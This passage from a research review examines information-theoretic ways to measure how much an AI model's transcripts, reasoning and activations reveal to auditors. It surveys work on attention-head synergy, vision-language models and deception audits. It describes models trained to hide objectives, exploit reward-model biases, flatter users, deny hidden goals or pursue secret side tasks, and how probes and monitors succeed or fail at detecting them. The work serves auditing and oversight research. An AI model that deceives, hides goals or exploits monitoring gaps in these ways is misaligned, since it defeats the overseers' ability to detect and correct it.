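A single solution provides only one record, so GPT-4o-mini rewrites the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A small language model converts each step, each set of earlier steps and each answer into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into ten categories. The CVX method then calculates BROJA.

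On about 750 problems from PRMBench, a collection in which annotators have marked the redundant steps, the score classified 61.9 per cent of steps correctly. A method that measures how similar a step is to the earlier text classified 51.6 per cent correctly, and one that measures how much a step reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token classified 48.4 per cent correctly. If redundant and other steps were about equally common, these two methods did about as well as guessing, and the 10-point gain over them is real progress. On the same assumption, though, 61.9 per cent accuracy corresponds to only 0.04 bits of information per step about whether the step is redundant.

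With ten categories for each of the three variables, the rule of thumb requires more than 4,000 records, and SLIDER has about 50. Even for a single source, the first-order bias is about 1.2 bits, out of a possible 3.3. The paper describes no correction for this bias and no comparison with shuffled data. It reports that, for one step of one problem, raising the number of clusters from 10 to 20 nearly tripled the estimated synergy, from 0.12 to 0.34, though unique information remained the largest part.

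That problem also shows what the score measures. James runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour, so the answer, his weekly running time in hours, is x/2. The first step of the solution already mentions x, so for an observer who can read exact numbers, the earlier steps determine the answer and no later step can have unique information. Yet SLIDER assigns 0.71 of unique information to the fourth step, where the model first writes down the result, only because the vectors and clusters blur the exact value of x. Without this loss, SLIDER couldn't distinguish the step that first works out the answer from one that repeats it. The score is closer to a measure of usable information, since writing the result down makes it easier to read without adding to what the earlier text determines.

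For a whole solution, the repetition index is the number of steps with a positive score. On 1,000 school maths problems, Halder and colleagues report correlations between this index and the length of the reasoning of 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they compare averages over 50 groups of solutions of similar length, which removes most of the variation between individual solutions. Also, even if SLIDER flagged steps at random, longer solutions would tend to have higher counts, at least up to the limit of about ten steps that the researchers set when dividing up long solutions. The share of flagged steps would have been a fairer measure.

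They then used the index to choose training data. They had two solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and chose between them to build training sets with more or less repetition. Models trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter reasoning, and accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent throughout. But repetitive solutions also tend to be longer, and the experiment doesn't include the obvious comparison, a model trained on the shorter solution of each pair.

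A score like this might help an auditor decide which parts of a long log to read first. It can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote, because the two sources and the target are all text.

### Decomposing information over time

To study the inside of a language model, several groups have used integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to systems that change over time. Take two units, such as two attention heads, and let X₁ and X₂ be their activity at one token and Y₁ and Y₂ their activity at the next. The quantity to decompose is the information that the present state of the pair gives about its next state:

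I(X₁, X₂; Y₁, Y₂)

At each of the two tokens, this information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second unit, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. One part is information that only one unit holds at the first token and both hold at the second, as when one unit copies the other. Another is information that only the two units together provide at the first token, and that one unit alone provides at the second.

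Studies of language models mainly use two of the 16 parts. Persistent redundancy is information that each unit provides at both times. If two units always show the same bit and that bit never changes, they have 1 bit of persistent redundancy. Persistent synergy is information that only the pair provides at both times. If two bits change at random from one token to the next but their exclusive-or stays the same, neither bit alone predicts anything, yet the pair carries 1 bit of persistent synergy. Riedl's pairwise measure is broader because it counts all information that is synergistic at the first time, whatever form it takes at the second.

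There are nine mutual informations to measure, since each unit or the pair can predict each unit or the pair. That leaves seven of the 16 parts undetermined, so the choice of redundancy measure matters even more than in ordinary PID. Suppose two heads have nothing to do with each other. Each holds a random bit that stays the same from one token to the next. One would expect 1 bit that remains unique to the first head, 1 bit that remains unique to the second, and nothing else. A measure that finds no redundancy in the two-bit copy gives exactly this answer. If we use MMI throughout, we get the following instead:

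| At the first token | Redundant at the next | Unique to head 1 at the next | Unique to head 2 at the next | Synergistic at the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The parts still add up to the correct total of 2 bits. But persistent synergy alone is 2 bits, and negative parts offset it, even though the heads never interact. This happens because MMI assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, and here that mistake occurs twice, once in each direction of time. For any two independent heads, persistent synergy under MMI is twice the information that the less predictable head gives about its own next state. A high value may therefore mean only that both heads change slowly.

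### The synergistic middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this method to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They had the models write 100 tokens in response to each of 60 short prompts, from grammar corrections to requests for stories. An attention head produces a vector at every token, and the researchers kept only the vector's length, so each head yielded a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For the DeepSeek model they used its "experts", sub-networks that the model switches on for only some tokens.

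Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged the results for each head. They then ranked the heads on both measures and scored each head by the difference between its ranks, with a high score meaning more synergy relative to redundancy. In all the models, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated near the input and the output. They call the middle region a "synergistic core" and compare it with a similar pattern in the human brain. Because ranks are relative, however, some heads will count as synergistic in any network. The scores therefore show where the more synergistic heads are, but not how much synergy the model has.

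To test whether the pattern follows from the architecture, the paper examines saved copies of the model Pythia-1B from different stages of training. The pattern is absent at the start and emerges gradually, so training produces it. It remains unclear what the pattern reflects, because training might also make the activity of middle-layer heads change more slowly, or make it less similar from one head to another. Either could raise their synergy rank without any joint processing. A useful check would pair each head with a time-shifted recording of another, which would preserve how slowly each one changes, but the paper reports no such comparison. The methods section gives I_min as the redundancy measure, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI (Rosas is an author of both papers). Both measures find 1 bit of redundancy in the two-bit copy.

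Reducing each head's vector to its length loses a great deal of information. A vector might point one way when the model is about to approve an invoice and the opposite way when it is about to refer it, with the same length in both cases. The length then gives no information about the decision, even though the vector determines it. Like binning, the reduction can also create synergy. Suppose the direction of one head's vector matches the decision, while its length is the exclusive-or of the decision and the length of a second head's vector. The first vector alone determines the decision, but an analyst who sees only the two lengths finds 1 bit of synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification and can't capture everything a head encodes. They also use the heads' own activity at the next token as the target, which may have little to do with any action an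 auditor cares about.

They also intervened on the models, which most studies do not do. Switching off heads in order of synergy rank changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order. In another test, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

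This shows that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas randomly chosen heads come from all layers, so the damage could depend on the layer. Comparing high-ranking and low-ranking heads from the same layer could separate the two explanations. However, several earlier studies found that models can lose middle layers without much harm, so being in the middle doesn't obviously make a head important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information.

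They also retrained a small Qwen maths model, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from whether it succeeds, updating the synergistic half gave clearly better results than updating the redundant half, and somewhat better results than updating a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no difference. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning relying more on generalisation and supervised training more on memorisation. Each condition had only five runs, and for each run they reported the best of several checkpoints on the same benchmark. These limitations matter little for the large gap between the synergistic and redundant halves, but they make the smaller advantage over random heads less certain.

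Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same reduction to lengths and the same two parts. They studied a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters as it solved school maths problems, and also found that persistent synergy was strongest relative to redundancy in the middle layers. But a distinct middle region appeared only when they measured the attention steps as well as the feed-forward steps. With the feed-forward steps alone, synergy grew gradually towards the later layers.

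Their best evidence about the middle layers comes from a probe rather than PID. They wrote short sequences that follow the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", then trained the probe to recognise the rule from one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe did best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream, and in the same layers it became harder to tell which word was present. So the middle layers seem to represent something more abstract than individual words, but the experiment doesn't show whether high-synergy heads are responsible. Zhang and colleagues removed heads from a Gemma model in order of their scores, and the high-synergy heads again mattered most, but their test leaves the same doubt about depth.

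The apparently opposite results in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) probably reflect the size of the sample and don't contradict the findings about the middle layers. The study used a related method, recording which earlier token each head attended to most on 500 maths problems. Interaction information was negative for every group of three heads, which Bouchaffra reads as redundancy. In the first layer of BERT, however, nearly every pair of heads has a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Mutual information takes this value when each problem produces its own unique pattern in every head. Any two heads then look like perfect copies of each other, even if they are unrelated, and interaction information is negative for the same reason.

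Bouchaffra also removed the 20 per cent of heads in GPT-2 with the lowest scores. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. For removals below about 12 per cent, random removal sometimes did better. A score can evidently rank heads usefully even when the information estimates behind it are unreliable, so the other removal experiments should be read with caution too.

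### Images, questions and answers

Models that answer questions about pictures have two natural sources, the image and the question. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) examined 26 such models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Their target is the model's own answer, as an audit of behaviour would require. They use BROJA with the BATCH estimator, and each source is the average of the vectors that represent the image or the text.

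Redundancy and the image's unique information were small throughout. Synergy made up a large share of the information for general visual reasoning and one test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. For medical images and another hallucination test, synergy was lower and the text had more unique information. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the model's prior knowledge. In one model they followed through training, synergy rose mainly while the model learned to follow instructions about images, and much less in the earlier stage that aligns image vectors with text vectors.

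Xiu and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and ran the model again to find out what the question alone predicts. This is practical, but it measures something slightly different from the information in the question, which should reflect the model's answers averaged over the real images that go with it. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question for nine images out of ten but has no preference when given noise. The question then predicts the model's behaviour well, but the noise test suggests it is useless, and the missing information may appear as synergy. Xiu and colleagues also checked the model's behaviour by measuring how much accuracy fell when they removed the image.

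Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, got very different results for LLaVA-1.5, which Xiu and colleagues also studied, and for its successor. At the last layer, about 82 per cent of the information was unique to language, about 6 per cent was unique to vision and less than 2 per cent was synergy.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of sources. At each layer, Wu and colleagues used the hidden states at the image's positions as one source and those at the question's positions as the other, rather than the original image and question. Suppose an image is red or blue, the question is either "Is it red?" or "Is it blue?", and all combinations are equally likely. The correct answer is an exclusive-or of the image and the question, so if these are the sources, all the information is synergy. But inside the network, information passes from the image's positions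 to the question's positions. The hidden states at the question's positions can then contain the answer, and the same bit becomes unique to language. An auditor who uses the hidden state as a source in place of a concealed instruction gets the same shift from synergy to unique information. A model can therefore combine image and question thoroughly and still show low synergy at the last layer.

Wu and colleagues interpret their result as a translation of visual evidence into language. They tested this by blocking the question's positions from reading the image's positions. As they had predicted, the information unique to vision and the synergy both rose. This supports the meaning of the parts better than the experiments on attention heads do, because the intervention blocked the specific route that the interpretation depends on and changed the parts in the predicted directions. The experiments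 on attention heads removed a head and measured the damage, which shows only that the head was useful.

The exact percentages are still doubtful. Wu and colleagues average the vectors, compress them further and then use normalizing flows to make the data roughly Gaussian. In artificial tests by Zhao and colleagues, both this kind of estimator and BATCH missed much of the known synergy. Averaging over all positions in an image can also discard information about where things are, which may be needed to answer a question such as whether the cup is to the left of the plate.

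### The case for PID in AI research

Riedl and Rosas argued in October 2026 that researchers should base claims about "emergence" in AI on PID. Some people use the word for circuits that span several attention heads, others for teams of agents that outperform a single agent, and others for people who do better with an AI than without one. Riedl and Rosas propose that in all these cases, a system is emergent only if it has synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They think simpler measures can often replace a full decomposition, provided that researchers say which parts of the decomposition those measures combine.

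A common vocabulary would help, since two people who disagree about emergence may have different targets in mind. But the definitions behind the criterion are disputed, so whether a system meets it can depend on the measure used. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no measure suits every purpose and that MMI may be inappropriate outside the Gaussian case.

In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people improved with an AI's help even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Rosas infer that the AI by itself provided almost no information about the outcome on these questions, so the improvement must be mostly synergy. This inference seems too quick, because an AI that gets a physics problem wrong may still supply the right formula, and whether it did so could predict the person's success without any information about the person. Riedl and Rosas mention that the study also estimated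 a PID directly and found positive synergy, which is stronger evidence.

Riedl and Rosas also offer several conjectures, including one about models that write out their reasoning. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so a problem that requires combining many things at once may not fit into it. They suggest that written reasoning turns such a problem into a series of simpler steps, each of which looks up results in the text. If so, models that reason in writing should show less synergy within each pass. This would help auditors, since more of the work would appear in the log, but it is still a prediction.

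Riedl and Rosas's advice on reporting is the part most directly useful for an audit. They recommend testing the whole procedure on small systems with known answers, including the two-bit copy, and repeating the analysis with a second redundancy measure that can disagree with the first. Riedl used I_min and MMI together, but those two measures can't disagree on the two-bit copy. They also distinguish several levels of evidence: detecting synergy, locating it, showing that it has a causal role, controlling it and predicting new results. Their table places the work on middle layers at the level of control because of the retraining experiment. Given the doubts about depth and about slowly changing heads, a safer claim is that the researchers can control performance by choosing heads with a certain score. Riedl and Rosas caution that a synergistic pattern in behaviour doesn't establish a synergistic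 mechanism.

### Logs and hidden states as sources

None of these studies uses a log and a hidden state as the two sources for a later action.

| Study | Sources | Target | What the analysis keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | Correct label | Exact activations |
| Riedl | Current guesses of two agents | Their next guesses | High or low |
| Halder and colleagues | One reasoning step and all earlier steps | Final answer | One of ten clusters |
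| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Two attention heads or experts | Their activity at the next token | Length of each vector |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two attention heads | Their activity at the next token | Length of each vector |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and question | Model's answer | Average vectors |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden states for image and for question | Answer | Compressed average vectors |

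Xiu and colleagues come closest to measuring behaviour, because their target is the model's own answer, but both of their sources are inputs that an outsider could see. Wu and colleagues use hidden states for both sources, so they can't measure what someone with only the text would miss.

One could combine these designs for the invoice model by giving it a concealed instruction in a random half of cases, then recording the log, the activations and the decision. The instruction gives the activations information that the log lacks. If the log were complete, the true value of internal access would be zero.

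## Controlled comparisons of access to outputs and access to internals

Several groups have directly compared what a model's outputs and its internals reveal, without using PID. They give one observer the outputs and another the activations, and compare how often each gets the right answer. Most report success rates or rankings, so an auditor who wants a measurement in bits has to convert the results.

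### Facts that models rarely state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model's activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than its output probabilities do. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. Each model generated about 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked them against the known answer. If the known answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured how often each scoring method gave the correct answer the higher score.

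The comparison used three output scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on the model's hidden state for the question and answer together. The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average it scored 40 per cent higher than the best output score, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

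One question asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. It never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. In about 9 per cent of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it. Choosing the generated answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

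An ordinary log contains no token probabilities, so someone who reads only transcripts would probably be at a larger disadvantage than the one measured here. But the probe learned from labelled examples, while the three output scores are fixed formulas, so some of the gap may come from training. A classifier trained on all three output scores would have been a fairer comparison. The choice of target matters even more. The maker of the Volvo B58 is public knowledge, so an outsider with a good reference book could check every answer in the log without any activations. The gap is therefore in the information usable by an observer who doesn't already know the facts.

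### Secrets that researchers planted

An auditor usually wants to find out something about the model itself. To create cases with a known answer, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then test which auditors can discover it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. They trained some versions of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a word without ever saying it, and others to answer as if the user were a woman (or a man) while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, without revealing what the instructions said. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. As a baseline, the researchers gave it a single prompt and reply, and they then added readings from the activations.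 One reading, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the tokens that score highest. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret.

On ordinary prompts, these readings helped the auditor in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before the secret was planted, didn't help, except slightly with Base64. This control is worth copying because anyone can run the original Gemma on the logged text, so its activations contain only what an outsider could compute. Anything the trained model's activations add must come from the training, which the outsider didn't see.

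When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods did not need activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and a similar method, in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for gender and for Base64. Reading activations helped less, probably because a model can refuse to answer without drawing on the secret. Almost no method worked for the secret word.

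Prefilling requires only text, but it differs from reading a log because the auditor creates text that the model would not have produced in normal use, which enlarges O. A comparison with "outputs" should therefore specify whether the auditor could only read past conversations, could also question the model, or could also write the start of its replies.

The Base64 secret is a special case because the log contains the encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor because it cannot decode Base64, so the activations gave it usable information about a secret that the log already determined. Results also depend on how the researchers plant the secret. In an earlier draft, the training data for the two Gemma settings contained no unrelated conversations, which made activation methods unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

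In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated the same model without knowing what was wrong with it. The researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It then began to exploit the other five.

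| What the team could use | Found the objective? | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| Questions to the model only | No | More than 70 |

Access to the training data, rather than access to the model's internals, may explain the whole difference between the teams in this table. All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the invented documents. The team without sparse autoencoders used prefilling and searched the training data, without ever looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have led the fastest team to the same documents.

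The fourth team could also have found this information by asking the model about the "Oxford study" that the documents cite, but they didn't think to. When asked, the model describes the study and can list all 52 biases. Because the experiment had only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, we can't learn much from it about the relative value of each kind of access.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations about AI safety. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It could submit ten guesses, and the researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

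With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needed no activations, raised success to 58.0 per cent by having a helper language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Similar tools for prefilling and for continuing the user's turn reached 51.6 and 53.2 per cent. Without the helper model, these methods did no better than chat because the agent used them poorly.

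Tools that read or changed activations helped the agent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. Its average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Individual cases varied a great deal. For one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though automated prefilling reached 15.

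Extra information can't make an ideal observer worse, so the lower scores must come from how the agent used the tools. Some readings misled the agent, and others were accurate but the agent didn't see what they implied. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the activations contain little information. For the same reason, we can't infer from prefilling's high success rate that a passive log contains much information.

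### Probes and transcript readers

A probe scores every case automatically, which removes the problem of a distracted agent. Researchers usually report the result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B in settings such as concealed insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 per cent of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The paper still considers this inadequate as a robust defence. To establish what only the hidden state reveals, a probe's score must also be compared with what can be detected from the text. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection competition, found that a small language model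 reading the transcripts scored close to the maximum on one of two validation sets before the competition had properly begun. The model could draw on the context and its own knowledge of the facts. Probes worked fairly well within a single scenario but could pick up irrelevant signals elsewhere.

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues made a larger comparison. They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant makes a statement that contradicts what it has reason to believe. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had a harmless main task and, in some cases, a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". They compared the probes with language-model monitors that read the transcript up to the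 same step.

For the largest Qwen model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The gap looks larger at a strict threshold. With false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor running on Kimi K3 did.

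We should be careful with this result because the probes had learned from a large labelled dataset, while the monitors received only instructions. The monitors also saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. For the Qwen model, the researchers' software also removed earlier reasoning from the text that produced the probe's activations, but that text presumably still contained the hidden task. If so, the task is a private input K, and as we saw earlier, disclosing K may be as useful as access to the activations. Giving a monitor the agent's full instructions would test this.

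Another experiment used two versions of Qwen3.6-27B that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one has it. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts look the same, and the text could not show which denials were false. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the honest ones. The two versions have different weights, so which one is running is a private input.

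AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight versions with hidden goals. The context of the question also matters. One version steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged almost all its denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users, so an auditor posing as a free user would have learned very little.

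Even in these experiments, an outsider might not need activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a simpler score, the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives to an admission and to a denial. Across the eight versions, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A company could provide these two probabilities without revealing anything else about the model's internals.

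Their main comparisons compare probes with monitors, and none uses a predictor that has both the transcript and the activations. An auditor needs such a predictor, because two sources with equal scores can still complement each other. In the earlier example with two 90 per cent predictors, each source alone gave 0.531 bits, but adding the activations to the log gave another 0.211 bits.

### Turning scores into bits

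Conditional probing estimates this value by comparing a predictor trained on the log with one trained on the log and activations together. On records that neither has seen, let p_O be the probability that the log predictor gave to the action that actually occurred, and p_OH the corresponding probability from the joint predictor. The estimate is

average of log₂(1/p_O) − average of log₂(1/p_OH)

Each average is a log loss, measured in bits. If the log predictor gave the actual action a probability of 0.6 and the joint predictor gave it 0.9, the joint predictor's loss on that record is lower by log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. The difference between the two average losses estimates the usable counterpart of I(T;H|O).

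Accuracy can't replace log loss here. All the predictors in this table are right 90 per cent of the time:

| Predictor | Share of invoices approved | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives "approve" 90 per cent | 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| Always 90 per cent sure of its guess | 50% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Certain in 80 per cent of cases, undecided in the rest | 50% | 0.200 | 0.800 |
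| Always 99 per cent sure | 50% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| Always 99.99 per cent sure | 50% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

The predictor in the top row gains no information because it only repeats how common approvals are. The value in the last row is negative because its predictor is far too confident. Usable information itself can't be negative, and the auditor can correct the overconfidence by fitting a rescaling of the probabilities on a separate set of records. AUROC has a similar limitation, since it depends only on how a predictor ranks the cases and not on the probabilities it gives them.

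Interpreting detection rates also requires knowing the base rate of deception. If half of all responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones provides 0.82 bits of information about whether a response is deceptive. If only one in 1,000 is deceptive, the same probe provides 0.006 bits out of a possible 0.011, and about ten of every eleven responses it flags are honest.

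In the experiment with the two Qwen models, T is whether the denial is false, O is the transcript and H is the activations. Suppose half of the denials are false. If the transcripts are identical, O gives no information about T, so the best predictor that uses only the log has a loss of 1 bit. If the probe raises an alarm, the probability that the denial is false is 0.94/(0.94 + 0.03), or about 97 per cent. Without an alarm it is about 6 per cent. A predictor that used these probabilities would have an average loss of 0.26 bits, so the activations add about 0.74 bits. A constant log can't contribute to synergy, so all of this is unique information in the hidden state. The true figure could be higher, because reducing the probe's score to an alarm discards detail. But if the auditor's log also included the probabilities of an admission and a denial, the activations might add much less.

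The estimated value of internal access depends on how good the log predictor is. Suppose a small text classifier has a loss of 0.70 bits and the joint predictor has a loss of 0.35. Internal access then seems to be worth 0.35 bits. If a large language model reading the same log gets its loss down to 0.40, that value falls to at most 0.05 bits unless the joint predictor also improves. EleutherAI's experience suggests that there is a real risk of overstating the value of internal access by using a weak log predictor. Imperfect training raises both losses, so the difference between them can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information. The auditor should also keep whole scenarios out of the training data, since a probe that has seen other steps of an episode may recognise the episode instead of the behaviour.

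### Visible reasoning and activations in plain English

The same method can show how much a model's written reasoning reveals. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anwar and colleagues have put this in information-theoretic terms: the reasoning C can help a monitor predict T only through what it adds to the prompt P, which is I(T;C|P). They also found that further training can make a model's reasoning more informative in this sense. The total then divides into three steps, without any need for PID:

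I(T;P,C,H) = I(T;P) + I(T;C|P) + I(T;H|P,C)

For the invoice model, suppose a predictor given the prompt has a loss of 0.80 bits, adding the reasoning lowers it to 0.45, and then adding the activations lowers it to 0.40. If the model approves half of all invoices, the prompt provides 0.20 bits, the reasoning adds 0.35 and the activations add 0.05. If the company removed the reasoning from the log, the activations could add up to 0.40 bits, even though the model had not changed.

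*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into text using two language models. One writes an English description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

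Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a calculator tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. In an automated version of the audit by Marks and colleagues, agents with these descriptions found the hidden objective more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. This is better evidence for the value of activations than the original contest between teams, because all the successful teams in that contest had the data.

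However, the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens. They also point out that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all their tests of whether the descriptions are informative. Those tests therefore don't measure what the descriptions add to a log.

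Denamganaï made that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A monitor had to pick out the true account of a conversation from several that differed in one or two details. The score is 0 per cent for a monitor with mismatched evidence and 100 per cent for perfect ranking. The monitor scored between 92 and 100 per cent with the transcript, but only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma with a description of the activations. Neither the activations nor a description of them can add information about details the transcript already determines, so the lower scores are unsurprising in principle, but the size of the drop shows how much detail is lost in translating activations into a description.

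He also tested something the transcript doesn't state: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He determined the correct label by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little. The probe's advantage is again in usable information, because someone who can query the model with the full prompt can also remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

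### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A probe can predict an action from a signal that has no effect on that action. Suppose the invoice model refers an invoice exactly when the amount is over a limit, which is true of half of all invoices. Its activations also record whether the supplier is new, and in 90 per cent of cases new suppliers go with large amounts and old suppliers with small ones. A probe that reads only the supplier signal predicts the action correctly 90 per cent of the time, which gives 0.531 bits of information about it. But if an engineer changes only the supplier signal in the activations, the model's decision never changes, whereas changing the amount signal always reverses it.

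Researchers therefore have to intervene to find out what information a model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but revealed in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activations at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, so the signal they had read seems to affect the answer. In a similar experiment, they tried to change the planned rhyme of a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time.

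In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for many components of a model at once, including its attention and feed-forward steps. They found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily the ones where intervening works best.

A monitor that reads something the model doesn't use can still be useful, but it depends on a correlation that may not last. If the company starts buying small items from new suppliers as often as large items, the supplier probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, even though the model still follows the same rule.
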